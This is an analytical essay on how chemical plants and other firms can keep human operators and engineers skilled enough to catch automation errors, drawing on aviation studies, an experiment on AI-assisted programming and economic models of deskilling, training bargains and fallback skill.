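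Three years later, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the regulator had no process for making sure that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The regulator was also not in a good position to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so the audit doesn't show whether they followed the advice.

The missing information was important because recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. The study was observational, so the link may exist because pilots who enjoy manual flying both practise more and fly better. The finding is still a good reason for a firm to record practice rather than assume it from length of service.

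A chemical plant could easily avoid the regulator's mistake. Many control systems already record when an operator switches a controller from automatic to manual. Counting each operator's switches every month, on the few controllers that matter, would show whether a policy of "run by hand when you can" has led anyone to do it. A supervisor is most likely to find that nobody has done so when the plant has had a quiet month.

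Vogel and colleagues say that refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping but that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. US process-safety rules require refresher training at least every three years for people who operate hazardous processes, but they set no minimum amount of hands-on practice. Companies may do much more, as Chevron has with its simulators, so an operator's chance to practise depends heavily on the employer.

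### Choosing how to practise

A plant has four main ways to keep a skill in use. It can train people on a simulator, have them run part of the process by hand at planned times, move them between jobs, or leave some of the real work unautomated.

| Method | What people exercise | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Rare procedures, diagnosis and teamwork | Building and updating the model, instructors, time away from the shift | The model no longer behaves like the plant |
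| Planned manual running | Hand skill and a feel for the plant as it is now | Some lost efficiency and a second person to watch | A mistake causes a real upset |
| Rotation | Knowledge of several jobs and how they connect | Slower work while people readjust | People rotate between jobs that contain no manual work |
| Retained hand work | The whole task, including its consequences | Part of the saving from automation | Ordinary human errors get into the plan or process |

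Simulators are the only reasonable way to practice handling dangerous events. *Drivers of immersive virtual reality adoption intention*, a study of virtual reality in the chemical industry, notes that recreating such events in a working plant can be dangerous, impractical and too expensive. On a simulator, an operator can practice responding to the failure of both cooling pumps ten times in an afternoon without damaging anything.

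The simulator doesn't always have to look like the control room, which matters for a small chemical firm that could hardly afford the full-scope simulators nuclear crews use. Gawron describes a 1969 experiment in which 60 Army trainees learned to operate a missile launch station. Some used a fully working panel, some used one without power and some used a reproduction, and all three groups forgot about the same amount. Klostermann and colleagues likewise found that physical realism mattered less for retention than whether the exercise made people think about the task as they would at work. A printed copy of the pump panel could therefore be enough for practising the order of the steps, but an operator learning how far to open a valve needs something that responds when he moves it.

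Planned periods of manual control suit slow processes in which people can undo a mistake. An operator might control the level in a storage tank by hand for half an hour while a colleague watches and the automatic shutdown stays active. Bainbridge proposed something similar in 1983. Practice on the real tank also teaches the operator how it behaves now, with its worn valve and slow gauge, which no simulator does.

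Nobody should start up a reactor just for practice. Kluge and colleagues report that after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned plants that restarting is hazardous because much happens at once and people run many automatic systems by hand. But most plants have to restart after maintenance anyway, and a supervisor can then give a leading role to the operator who has gone longest without one, once that operator has rehearsed on a simulator and has an experienced colleague alongside.

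Rotation is probably the cheapest method, because the plant is already paying for the work. One chemical-plant operator quoted by Klostermann and colleagues said that supervisors planned the roster so that everyone did everything regularly and knowledge didn't get lost, but that someone could still be away from a task long enough to lose the knowledge. A roster therefore needs a record of who has missed a turn. Changing the members of a crew may also help, since teams whose composition changed between training and testing worked together better after a period without practice. However, rotation can't preserve skill at work that has been automated, because an operator who moves between automated units only practices monitoring them.

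Continuing to do some work by hand gives the most complete practice, because people have to live with the results. Suppose the maintenance engineer builds the schedule herself one week in every eight. She has to do things that a classroom exercise would mostly leave out: find out that two jobs need the same crane, phone the supplier about the bearing, and learn afterwards that the job took twice as long as she had allowed.

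Military aviation offers some evidence that regular work maintains skill better than flying for practice alone. Gawron describes a 1967 study of 176 pilots, some of whom flew as part of their duties and some only to stay proficient. Those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies, in everything from take-off to tactics, and the deficiencies were greater among those who had done so for two years or more. The pilots with flying duties may have flown more, or been better from the start. A 1973 survey of Army aviators suggested instead that pilots could stop flying and take a refresher course later, which would produce better-qualified aviators at lower cost. That conclusion was a matter of opinion, and the approach would work only if the Army knew well in advance when it would need the pilots.

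The Bochum researchers tested an interface that directs the operator's eyes to the information needed for the next step. *Komplexität & Lernen*, a Ruhr-Universität Bochum newsletter about their project, reports promising results for errors after long gaps but still calls refresher training irreplaceable, especially active practice. Klostermann and colleagues say that this kind of guidance improved output and reduced errors while people had it, but did not stop the underlying skill from fading. The guidance is still worth having, but it won't help much if the failure that calls for manual control also takes down the display.

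A reasonable plan for the chemical plant would be to rehearse the loss of cooling on a simulator or mock-up several times a year, run one or two slow controllers by hand every month, and have the engineer build some schedules herself. Most of this time should go to skills that people will need without warning. The intervals are judgement calls, and the plant should shorten them if people do badly on their first attempt.

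### Does approving the software's output count as practice?

Approving an output gives an engineer no practice in producing it, and can give her practice in finding errors only if she looks for them herself and later learns whether she was right.

To build a schedule herself, she has to recall the rule that one cooling-water pump must stay available. When she only approves a schedule the software has built, there may be nothing on the screen to remind her of the rule. If recalling a memory is what keeps it accessible, she could approve thousands of jobs and still find the rule harder to recall every year.

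Symbolic rehearsal in the start-up experiments is the closest thing to approval that researchers have tested. It was much more demanding than clicking a button, since students had to order the steps and find errors in a written sequence, but they still made more mistakes than students who had practised. When they later had to choose between two endings to the procedure, they averaged less than one litre of gas, compared with 106 litres for the practice group. They had studied the procedure only a week before and mostly couldn't carry it out in the time allowed.

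The nuclear rules also distinguish between doing a job and overseeing it. An operator has to handle the controls, but a senior operator, who supervises others, may instead direct them while they do it. Directing is a fair substitute because the senior operator has to decide what should happen next and then sees how the plant responds. An engineer who signs a list of decisions that software has already made doesn't decide what should happen, and she sees the results only if she follows them up.

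Reviewing schedules would give the engineer the practice she needs if she met enough errors. Suppose the software makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 jobs and she approves 40 jobs a week. She then meets a serious mistake about once every 25 weeks. If she misses it and nothing breaks, she doesn't learn that it was there. Planting errors in training copies of the schedule could give her more to find.

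She could also plan ten of the forty jobs herself before opening the software's draft, then compare the two versions and find the reason for each difference. The differences will sometimes be things she missed and sometimes things the software left out, such as the pump. The maintenance crew could then tell her which jobs went wrong and why.

Nobody in the start-up experiments spent months approving a machine's decisions, so these conclusions about approval are inferred from similar tasks. They are still strong enough to settle how a plant should keep its list of when people last did each task. The date beside "build a maintenance schedule" should reset when the engineer drafts a schedule herself, not when she approves one.

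## How new engineers become experts when routine work is automated

A new engineer has never built a maintenance schedule, and software now does most of the work that would have taught her how. Within a few years she may be approving schedules alone, and she will have to find errors of a kind she has never made herself.

### The path from trainee to reviewer

Gavin Halse, a chemical process engineer who has worked in manufacturing since the 1980s, describes on instrumentation.co.za how graduates used to learn the job. They typically spent three years as engineers in training, often beside operators who knew their plants in detail. The operators scoffed at the graduates' theory, and the graduates made many mistakes. But the graduates could apply thermodynamics to a running plant, the operators' intuition was usually right, and together they solved hard problems.

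The table sets out a typical version of that path for the hypothetical chemical plant.

| Step | What the trainee does | What it teaches | What remains after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field rounds | Reads gauges, listens to pumps | What normal looks and sounds like | The walk, if the plant keeps it |
| Logging | Writes down readings and what changed | Which changes matter | A draft to sign |
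| Small scheduling decisions | Fits a few jobs into a week | How jobs get in each other's way | A finished schedule to approve |
| Supervised control | Runs a unit by hand with a colleague alongside | How the plant responds, and how fast | Start-ups and upsets |
| Independent judgement | Approves plans, decides when to stop | When to distrust a plan or a reading | All of it |

Automation removes most of the second and third steps, where mistakes do the least harm. A trainee who books one crane for two jobs finds out the same day and wastes an hour of somebody's time. If she never makes small scheduling decisions, she may make her first scheduling mistakes when she approves a whole week's work.

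The World Economic Forum's *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026) covers more than 80 industrial jobs and predicts growing demand for judgement and machine oversight. It classes about 40 per cent of future industrial skills as new or emerging. The Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, drew on more than 40 consultations, at least ten workshops and visits to factories. The framework is therefore a reasonable guide to the skills employers expect to need, but it doesn't show that recruits will acquire them.

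ACG, a pharmaceutical firm in Mumbai, shows how automation could keep new operators from gaining the expertise of experienced ones. According to Business Standard, one of its sites makes more than 5,000 products on equipment that is over sixty years old. Operators used to set up the machines from experience, but their settings varied, which hurt yield and quality. Machine-learning models trained on more than two years of past data now recommend the initial settings, and operators apply them and refine the models from the results. This seems like a real improvement, but the operators who refine the models today presumably learned by choosing settings themselves. New operators will start from the recommended settings and may not be able to recognize bad ones.

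### An experiment with programmers

The most direct experimental evidence on never-skilling comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. All were told to finish as fast as they could, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

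The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.39), though all 26 of its members finished the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time. The AI group did worse on the quiz, averaging 50 per cent against 67 per cent for the group without AI (InfoQ, 2026). Shen and Tamkin also put the gap at 17 per cent, although the difference they report, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is about 15 per cent. Either way, the gap is sizeable, at roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme, so the company had no commercial reason to want this result.

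The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault, probably because the people without AI had more faults to fix. They had a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. To fix those, they had to work out how the library behaved. This is a concern for oversight sandwiches, because a future reviewer whose first attempt goes smoothly gets little practice at finding faults.

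Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
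| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked without AI. Those who retyped the assistant's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, so typing the code doesn't seem to be enough to learn from it. However, nobody assigned people to these groups, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to start with. The highest score is also an average of only two people.

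The experiment also differs from work in a plant. It lasted about an hour, the quiz came straight afterwards, and the participants had no job that depended on knowing Trio. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ calls them mostly junior, so they resembled an experienced engineer moving to an unfamiliar unit more than a new graduate. Faulty code also fails within seconds of being run, whereas a bad maintenance schedule may take a week to cause problems, by which time the trainee has forgotten why she chose it. Working unaided might therefore teach her more slowly than it taught the programmers, unless somebody tells her how her decisions turned out.

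Other trials suggest that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. These comparisons between users have the same weakness as the six groups, but their results agree, so what a trainee asks the software to do probably matters more than whether she has it.

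### Claims that AI speeds up training

Schneider Electric, which makes electrical and automation equipment, reports a much better result. Its case appears in the World Economic Forum's *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026), a playbook for manufacturers. According to Business Standard, the company gave new technicians augmented-reality glasses that display manuals, equipment data, live diagnostics and suggested solutions, and time to mastery fell from 18 months to nine. Technicians also verify and improve the AI's suggestions, which is supposed to capture what veteran staff know.

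Business Standard doesn't explain what counted as mastery, or whether technicians had to demonstrate it without the glasses. If mastery means repairing a list of common faults within a set time, a technician who follows the displayed solution could reach it in nine months and be unable to diagnose any of the faults alone. The company would still benefit, because the repairs get done, but the nine-month figure would be little evidence of whether the technician could tell that a displayed diagnosis was wrong.

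Technicians may well learn something from using the glasses too. A technician who spends less time looking for a wiring diagram can see more faults in a month, and consulting a manual is more like asking for an explanation than asking for the answer. A fair test would give technicians from the old and new programmes the same unfamiliar faults, first without the glasses and then with the glasses displaying a few false diagnoses.

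Another Schneider case shows how hard it is to credit one tool. Interfax-Ukraine's *Schneider Electric plant in Wuhan recognized* reports that AI maintenance prompts and a mentoring system shortened repairs at the plant and cut turnover among technical staff from 48 to 6 per cent. HRM Asia's *AI is raising the bar* likewise credits AI "plus mentoring" with a shorter time to mastery there. If the turnover figures are annual and apply equally to everyone, about 37 of every 100 recruits would have stayed for 18 months before the change, and about 91 would now. The plant would have far more technicians with experience even if nobody learned anything from the AI. Mentors would also spend less time on people about to leave.

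### What trainees pay for being taught

A firm that teaches a worker a portable skill risks losing that worker to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1962 that trainees would therefore pay for such training by accepting lower wages while they learned. Firms would share the cost only for skills that were useful nowhere else. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI-assisted work.

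Most trainees can't pay cash for their training, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce, so they do routine work in exchange. *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. In a plant, a trainee's log entries and small schedules save a senior engineer time, and the engineer spends some of it teaching. Once software writes the log and the schedule, the trainee has less to offer in return for teaching.

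*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models what happens to this bargain. The result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In the model, a career with a ratio above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72) is at least as profitable as before AI, and the length of training is fixed. Below e, the senior person has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could make the career collapse.

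A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where e can come from. Let an expert produce 1 unit a year and a trainee x, all of which the firm keeps during training. Both sides discount the future at a rate r. A trainee who leaves takes her knowledge with her, worth x/r. If she stays until training ends at time T, she will have an expert's knowledge, worth 1/r on that date. To keep her, the firm must never let the first value exceed the second, so the most it can teach her by time t is:

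x(t) = e^(−r(T − t))

Discounted to the start, her work is worth T × e^(−rT) to the firm. This value is highest when T = 1/r, which means she starts at 1/e, or 37 per cent, of an expert's output. The firm has to teach her enough to reach that level without getting anything in return.

Now suppose free software matches anyone below a level a. The firm gets nothing from a trainee until she passes that level. If a is under 37 per cent, the bargain doesn't change, because she would have started above it anyway. If a is higher, the firm has to bring her up to a for nothing, and the paid-for part of her training shrinks to ln(1/a)/r. With an invented discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the figures are:

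| Level AI matches (share of expert's output) | Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Value of trainee's work to the firm, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 5 years | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 49% |
| 95% | 1.05 | 3 months | 13% |

The loss is small at first and then becomes steep. The table leaves out the cost of the senior engineer's teaching time, so a firm might stop taking trainees well before the last row. Training also gets shorter as the bargain gets worse, which is a reason to be careful about treating a shorter traineeship as a success in itself.

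AI can also improve the bargain by making experts more productive. If software alone matched half of an expert's old output but doubled the output of an expert who used it, the ratio would be 4, and taking on a trainee would be worth twice as much to the firm as before. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that there was "a race" between these two effects.

Plants differ from this model in ways that probably help. They pay trainees a proper wage, and much of what an operator learns is useful only on that site, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. By Becker's reasoning, the firm has its own motive to teach such site-specific skills. General skills, such as tuning a controller or planning a shutdown, are at greater risk of going untaught. The simplified version of the model also assumes that trainees learn whatever the firm decides to teach. Shen and Tamkin's programmers could have learned Trio,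 but many of them let the assistant do the work.

### Ways to keep the early steps

One remedy is to make trainees attempt a problem before they consult AI. In *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) report that the oil company Shell requires junior staff to frame the problem, test their assumptions and produce a baseline analysis on their own before using AI to refine it. The article reports better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures and doesn't specify whether any of these juniors work in plants. Goel, Martin and Kaffe work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on such problems.

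In a survey of 70 senior executives, 53 per cent cited slower development of junior staff as a sign of declining capability. Only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling. These are executives' impressions, mostly of office work, but the figure for companies with a plan is probably reliable because executives would know whether their company had one.

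Singh and colleagues list two other remedies, citing work by Keren and colleagues: requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and increasing their access to it in stages. At the chemical plant, the new engineer might have to build 20 weekly schedules by hand before she could open the software's draft. But if a clash like the one involving the two cooling-water pumps comes up in one week out of 20, she has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 20 schedules, and would need about 60 for a 95 per cent chance. She could see it much sooner if a supervisor chose past weeks that contained the clashes every reviewer should know.

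The results from programming suggest an order for staged access. At first, the software could answer the new engineer's questions about the plant, such as why the two pumps must never be out of service together. After she passes an unaided test, it could compare her finished schedule with its own. In the last stage, she would gain the right to approve its drafts. The programmers who had AI repeatedly check and fix their work got the lowest scores, so in the second stage the software could report that a schedule contains a clash and leave her to find it.

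Instructions alone may not keep trainees from using the tool. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record screens. A plant can solve the problem more easily by withholding a trainee's login to the scheduler until she has done her unaided cases.

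A trainee also needs time in the job. Schneider Electric has launched a 12-month programme for 50 recruits, with mentoring and two six-month rotations. But a year is short for learning about rare events. If a reactor starts up once every two years, a trainee on a 12-month placement has about an even chance of seeing a startup.

### Who is left to teach

All these remedies work better with an experienced person nearby to explain why a schedule failed. Halse writes that by 2026 many of the operators who taught his generation had retired, leaving plants with fewer and less experienced people, and engineers with heavier workloads. This is one engineer's impression, without numbers, but a plant can check it against its own staff list by counting the people who learned the work manually and noting when each expects to leave. Average age is a poor measure, because a 58-year-old who joined after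 automation may never have run the unit by hand.

Suppose six such operators remain, one retires at the end of each of the next six years, and each can take one trainee at a time for a full three years. If the plant starts now, they can train five people. The first two to retire won't have time to finish training anyone, the next three can train one person each, and the last can train two. If the plant waits two years, they can train only two people, and later recruits will have to learn from colleagues who learned with the software.

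## What it costs a firm to keep expertise in reserve

When an engineer practises work that software could do, the firm loses some output now and benefits only if the automation fails. Suppose that simulator sessions, hand-built schedules and time with trainees cost the chemical plant $40,000 a year. Suppose also that serious automation failures happen about once in ten years, and that practice raises the chance that staff catch one in time from 30 to 80 per cent. In an average year, practice then prevents 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5) of the damage that one uncaught failure would do, so it pays for itself if that damage exceeds $800,000 ($40,000/0.05).

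These figures are invented, and few plants could supply real ones. A manager can find the $40,000 in the accounts but may see only one serious failure in a career, and nobody has measured the 30 or the 80. The spending is also easy to cut because it has no visible benefit in nine years out of ten.

Economists and management researchers have begun to model this choice in more detail. Nobody has fitted their models to data from a plant, so the figures below come from equations and simulations with assumed values. The models can show how a firm might lose its reserve of skill, but not how likely that loss is or how large it would be.

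### How early gains can hide a later loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose skill grows with practice and fades without it:

dS/dt = k[Smax(1 − u) − S]

S is the worker's current skill, and Smax is the level she would reach by doing all the work herself. The share of work that goes to AI is u, and k sets how fast skill adjusts. Skill stops changing when the bracket equals zero, at S = Smax(1 − u). If AI does a constant 70 per cent of the work, her skill settles at 30 per cent of Smax.

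This takes years. In most of their examples, Caosun and Aral set k at 0.3 a year, so skill moves half the remaining distance to its new level every 2.3 years. Output can look excellent in the meantime. In a simple version of their model, output equals S + au − cu², where a is the productivity AI adds and c reflects how this gain tapers off as AI takes on less suitable work. The table uses invented values of a = 0.8 and c = 0.15, with u fixed at 0.7. Without AI, both skill and output would stay at 1.

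| Years after adoption | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Long run | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the person deciding cares about later years. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 33 per cent a year for a manager who expects to stay three years. At that rate, total output in the table is worth about 15 per cent more than output without AI. At 10 per cent, the rate they use for a worker planning a ten-year career, it is worth about 4 per cent less.

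In Caosun and Aral's example, the manager gives AI 26 per cent of the work, which leaves the worker with 75 per cent of her potential skill. If the choice were hers, she would give it 14 per cent and keep 86 per cent of her potential skill. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off over her career than if the firm had never adopted AI. They also find that someone who foresees the whole decline may still adopt AI, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Warning managers about deskilling may therefore change little if their bonuses depend on this year's output.

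In the model, tools that help weaker workers more than stronger ones can split a workforce permanently. In one simulation, workers who start above a third of their potential eventually reach all of it, while those who start below a third lose all their skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, get a similar split by assuming that people rely more on AI whenever it outperforms their own work. In their model, more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill. Both models assume that delegating work erodes skill, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of a split. The risk of a split still gives a plant another reason to delay a new engineer's access to the scheduler until she can build a schedule herself.

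The main weakness of Caosun and Aral's model, as they acknowledge, is its assumption that using AI always reduces skill. This assumption is much more realistic for an engineer who approves schedules without reading them than for one who asks the software why both pumps can't be out of service together. The model also leaves out new skills that engineers might gain, such as spotting the software's typical errors.

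*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper, extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main simulation, the firm saves money immediately and loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough seniors. The share of its work left uncovered reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. These dates are not forecasts. They depend on an assumed pace of AI adoption and on how fast AI takes over work that now requires experience, which nobody has measured. But the delay is plausible, and a firm that judged the change by its accounts would see several good years before the losses began.

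### Whom the firm keeps in practice

Singh and colleagues separate two kinds of improvement in AI. Capability is how good its output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. Scheduling software becomes more capable if it finds cheaper schedules, and more reliable if it breaks down less often. In their model, a firm chooses how much work to give to a worker who is less productive than the AI. Giving her more work lowers output now but leaves her more skilled when the AI fails.

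Suppose that keeping an engineer involved reduces output by 2 units this year but lets her produce 20 more units next year whenever the software is down. If the software is down 5 per cent of the time, the firm gets back 1 unit, which is less than it gave up, but at 20 per cent it gets back 4. Better schedules next year wouldn't change this benefit, because her extra skill matters only when the software is down. A firm that can't lose workers to competitors therefore looks only at the software's reliability next year when deciding how much fallback skill is worth having.

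But reliability also affects how much practice she needs. In the model, the share of work that must go through her to keep her skill steady is:

g/(fπ + g)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, g is how fast skill fades when the AI does the work, and f is how fast it grows with practice. With the values from their illustrations (f = 0.5 and g = 0.3), the share is 57 per cent if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, 86 per cent if it fails 10 per cent of the time and 98 per cent if it fails 1 per cent of the time. As the AI fails less often, skill costs more to keep and the firm has less use for it. This result relies on the assumption that people learn partly by taking over when the AI fails. A plant can make learning less dependent on real failures by simulating ones that its software no longer produces.

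In the model, if workers can't change employers, a firm gives the most practice to its least-skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and the extra skill raises their wages least. If workers can move, this can reverse. When firms pay the same wage, workers choose the one where they will learn more, so firms compete by offering practice. They then offer the most to skilled workers just below the AI's level, because these workers lose the firm less output while they practise and their added skill is worth more on the labour market.

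Mobility also changes the effect of better AI. When workers can move between firms, a more capable system leads firms to offer more practice, because in the model workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can increase or reduce practice, and in one simulation firms offer the most practice when the AI fails about half the time. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, mobility reduces practice instead, because of the same problem with portable skills as in the apprenticeship bargain.

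The reversal would be worrying for a plant, because a chemical firm with many competitors nearby might give simulator time and interesting problems to its best operators to keep them. The weakest operator could still be alone in the control room at 3:30 a.m. when the cooling fails. In the model, the value of skill is its average contribution, but a plant needs enough skill on every shift. A plant can use practice to attract good staff, but it should set a minimum amount of practice for everyone who might have to take over.

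### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with help from an automated checker. Human skill adds evidence even while the checker works, so a better checker makes that skill less useful day to day. If software already catches nearly every clash in a maintenance schedule, for example, extra practice helps an engineer prevent very few additional clashes. The firm then cuts practice until the last hour is worth what it costs.

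Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each pays the full cost of the errors it misses and chooses its spending on practice and training accordingly. Each organisation's checker works for a long period and then fails.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
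| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 1 period without it | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

All these figures are simulated. Out of 1,000 errors, the organisation with the strongest checker would miss 7 while the checker works and 785 when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the organisation would miss 132 while it works and 250 when it first fails. People with no training for the task would miss 874, so by the time the strongest checker fails, its users are only slightly better than novices. They recover because the organisation starts retraining at once. The simulation's periods have no fixed length, so ten periods without a reliable check could mean ten shifts or ten months.

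The firm with the strongest checker may have chosen well. In the simulation, checkers are unavailable a fifth of the time. Averaged over periods with and without a working checker, this firm misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent for the firm with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent. The strongest checker is the better choice if errors do about as much harm whenever they happen and people can correct them later. It is harder to defend if an error during an outage could injure someone.

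The pattern of interruptions matters as well as their total length. If a checker fails at random in one period out of five, one failure gives little warning of the next. If failures come in long runs, the first bad period is a sign of more to come, and the organisation in the model has more reason to rebuild skill. A plant therefore can't work out how much skill it needs from a supplier's promised availability alone, whether that is 80 or 99 per cent.

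A better checker doesn't always reduce the value of expertise. A display of detailed vibration patterns may be useful only to someone who knows what a failing bearing looks like, so installing it could make training more worthwhile. In Gan and Gan's model, the reverse can also happen if staff catch few errors and are allowed hardly any false alarms.

The simulation also estimates the cost of requiring a firm to always have enough skill to catch half the errors without its checker. The requirement adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because their users already meet it. With the strongest checker, it raises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors by about 15 per cent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still a third less than the 1.203 with the middle checker. On these assumptions, a plant should buy the stronger checker and spend part of the saving on practice.

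### How much skill must last until help arrives

A promise to retrain staff after a failure doesn't protect the plant until the training has had time to work. Suppose it needs skill K for a task, staff keep a share q of their skill from one period to the next, and new training starts to help L periods after the failure begins. Gan and Gan's rule for the skill it must hold at the start is:

K/q^(L − 1)

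In one example, a plant needs a skill level of 1, 90 per cent of its skill survives each period, and training takes four periods. If the plant starts with exactly 1, its skill drops to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the new training helps. To have 1 left at that point, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

The extra 37 per cent is in skill, as Gan and Gan measure it, not in the number of staff. Suppose the plant wants its staff to catch 90 per cent of a certain error without the checker while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of correct entries. If they start at 90 per cent, they will catch about 81 per cent by the fourth period. They would need to start at about 96 per cent to still be catching 90 per cent by then.

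Training already under way reduces how much skill the plant needs at the start. If earlier courses add 0.1 units of skill in each of the next three periods, they replace what staff lose, and the plant can start with 1 unit. The plant also needs less if a retired operator can come back within a day, or if staff keep their skill by doing the work by hand during the failure. But it shouldn't count on someone who has only said he might be available.

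### Testing the reserve with planted errors

To use this rule, a plant needs to measure skill. Counting how many errors staff catch isn't enough, because someone who flags everything catches them all. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a real signal from noise:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that someone catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct entries they wrongly flag. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.282 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645.

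Suppose engineers working without the software review training schedules that contain 100 planted errors and 100 verified entries. They catch 50 of the errors and wrongly flag 5 correct entries. Their d', which measures how well they tell errors from correct entries, is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Another team catches 70 errors but wrongly flags 20 correct entries, so its d' is lower, at 0.524 − (−0.842), or 1.366, even though it finds more errors. To catch 90 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms, a team would need a d' of 2.926.

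The same test can show whether people use the software checker well. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the first team has a d' of 1.645 alone and the checker has 2.5 alone. If their evidence is independent and the team combines it perfectly, their joint d' is √(1.645² + 2.5²), or 2.993, and the team catches 91 per cent of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If the team scores only 2.5 with the checker, it adds nothing to what the checker achieves alone, perhaps because it defers to the checker or because both rely on the same evidence.

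With 100 errors and 100 correct entries, the standard error of the first team's d' is about 0.25, so its true value could easily be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1. The test is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90 per cent, but not to detect a small decline since the last test. Testing 400 correct entries would reduce the standard error to 0.16. A plant could also pool results across teams or wait longer between tests.

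Planted errors test only whether engineers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Engineers may also search harder when every second job in a training schedule is wrong than they do in normal work. The test therefore shows at most that an engineer can find a clash, not that she looks for one before approving forty real jobs.

### When other people bear the harm

A firm has less reason to prevent harm that it doesn't pay for. In the opening example, practice costs $40,000 a year. If an uncaught failure would cause $2 million of damage, practice prevents an average of $100,000 of damage a year, so it is worthwhile. But if the firm bears only 30 per cent of the damage, practice saves the firm only $30,000 a year, and it has a financial reason to stop. Workers, neighbours and customers bear the rest of the damage, as they did at Longford.

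Gan and Gan simulate the same problem for an organisation with the middle checker. If the organisation bears all the harm, its staff catch 50 per cent of errors when the checker first fails. If it bears only 30 per cent of the harm, they catch 23 per cent. In the second case the organisation keeps less than a quarter as much skill as in the first, even though its staff and software are the same and it foresees the consequences.

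Making firms liable for more of the harm would reduce this gap, if courts can establish what happened and the firm has enough money to pay. But it would not guarantee a minimum level of skill, because a firm that pays for all the harm may still decide that a rare failure isn't worth preparing for, as the firm with the strongest checker does. A regulator that wants protection during every failure would have to require it directly. Gan and Gan would base such a rule on how many errors staff can catch, whereas existing legal minimums are set in shifts or landings.

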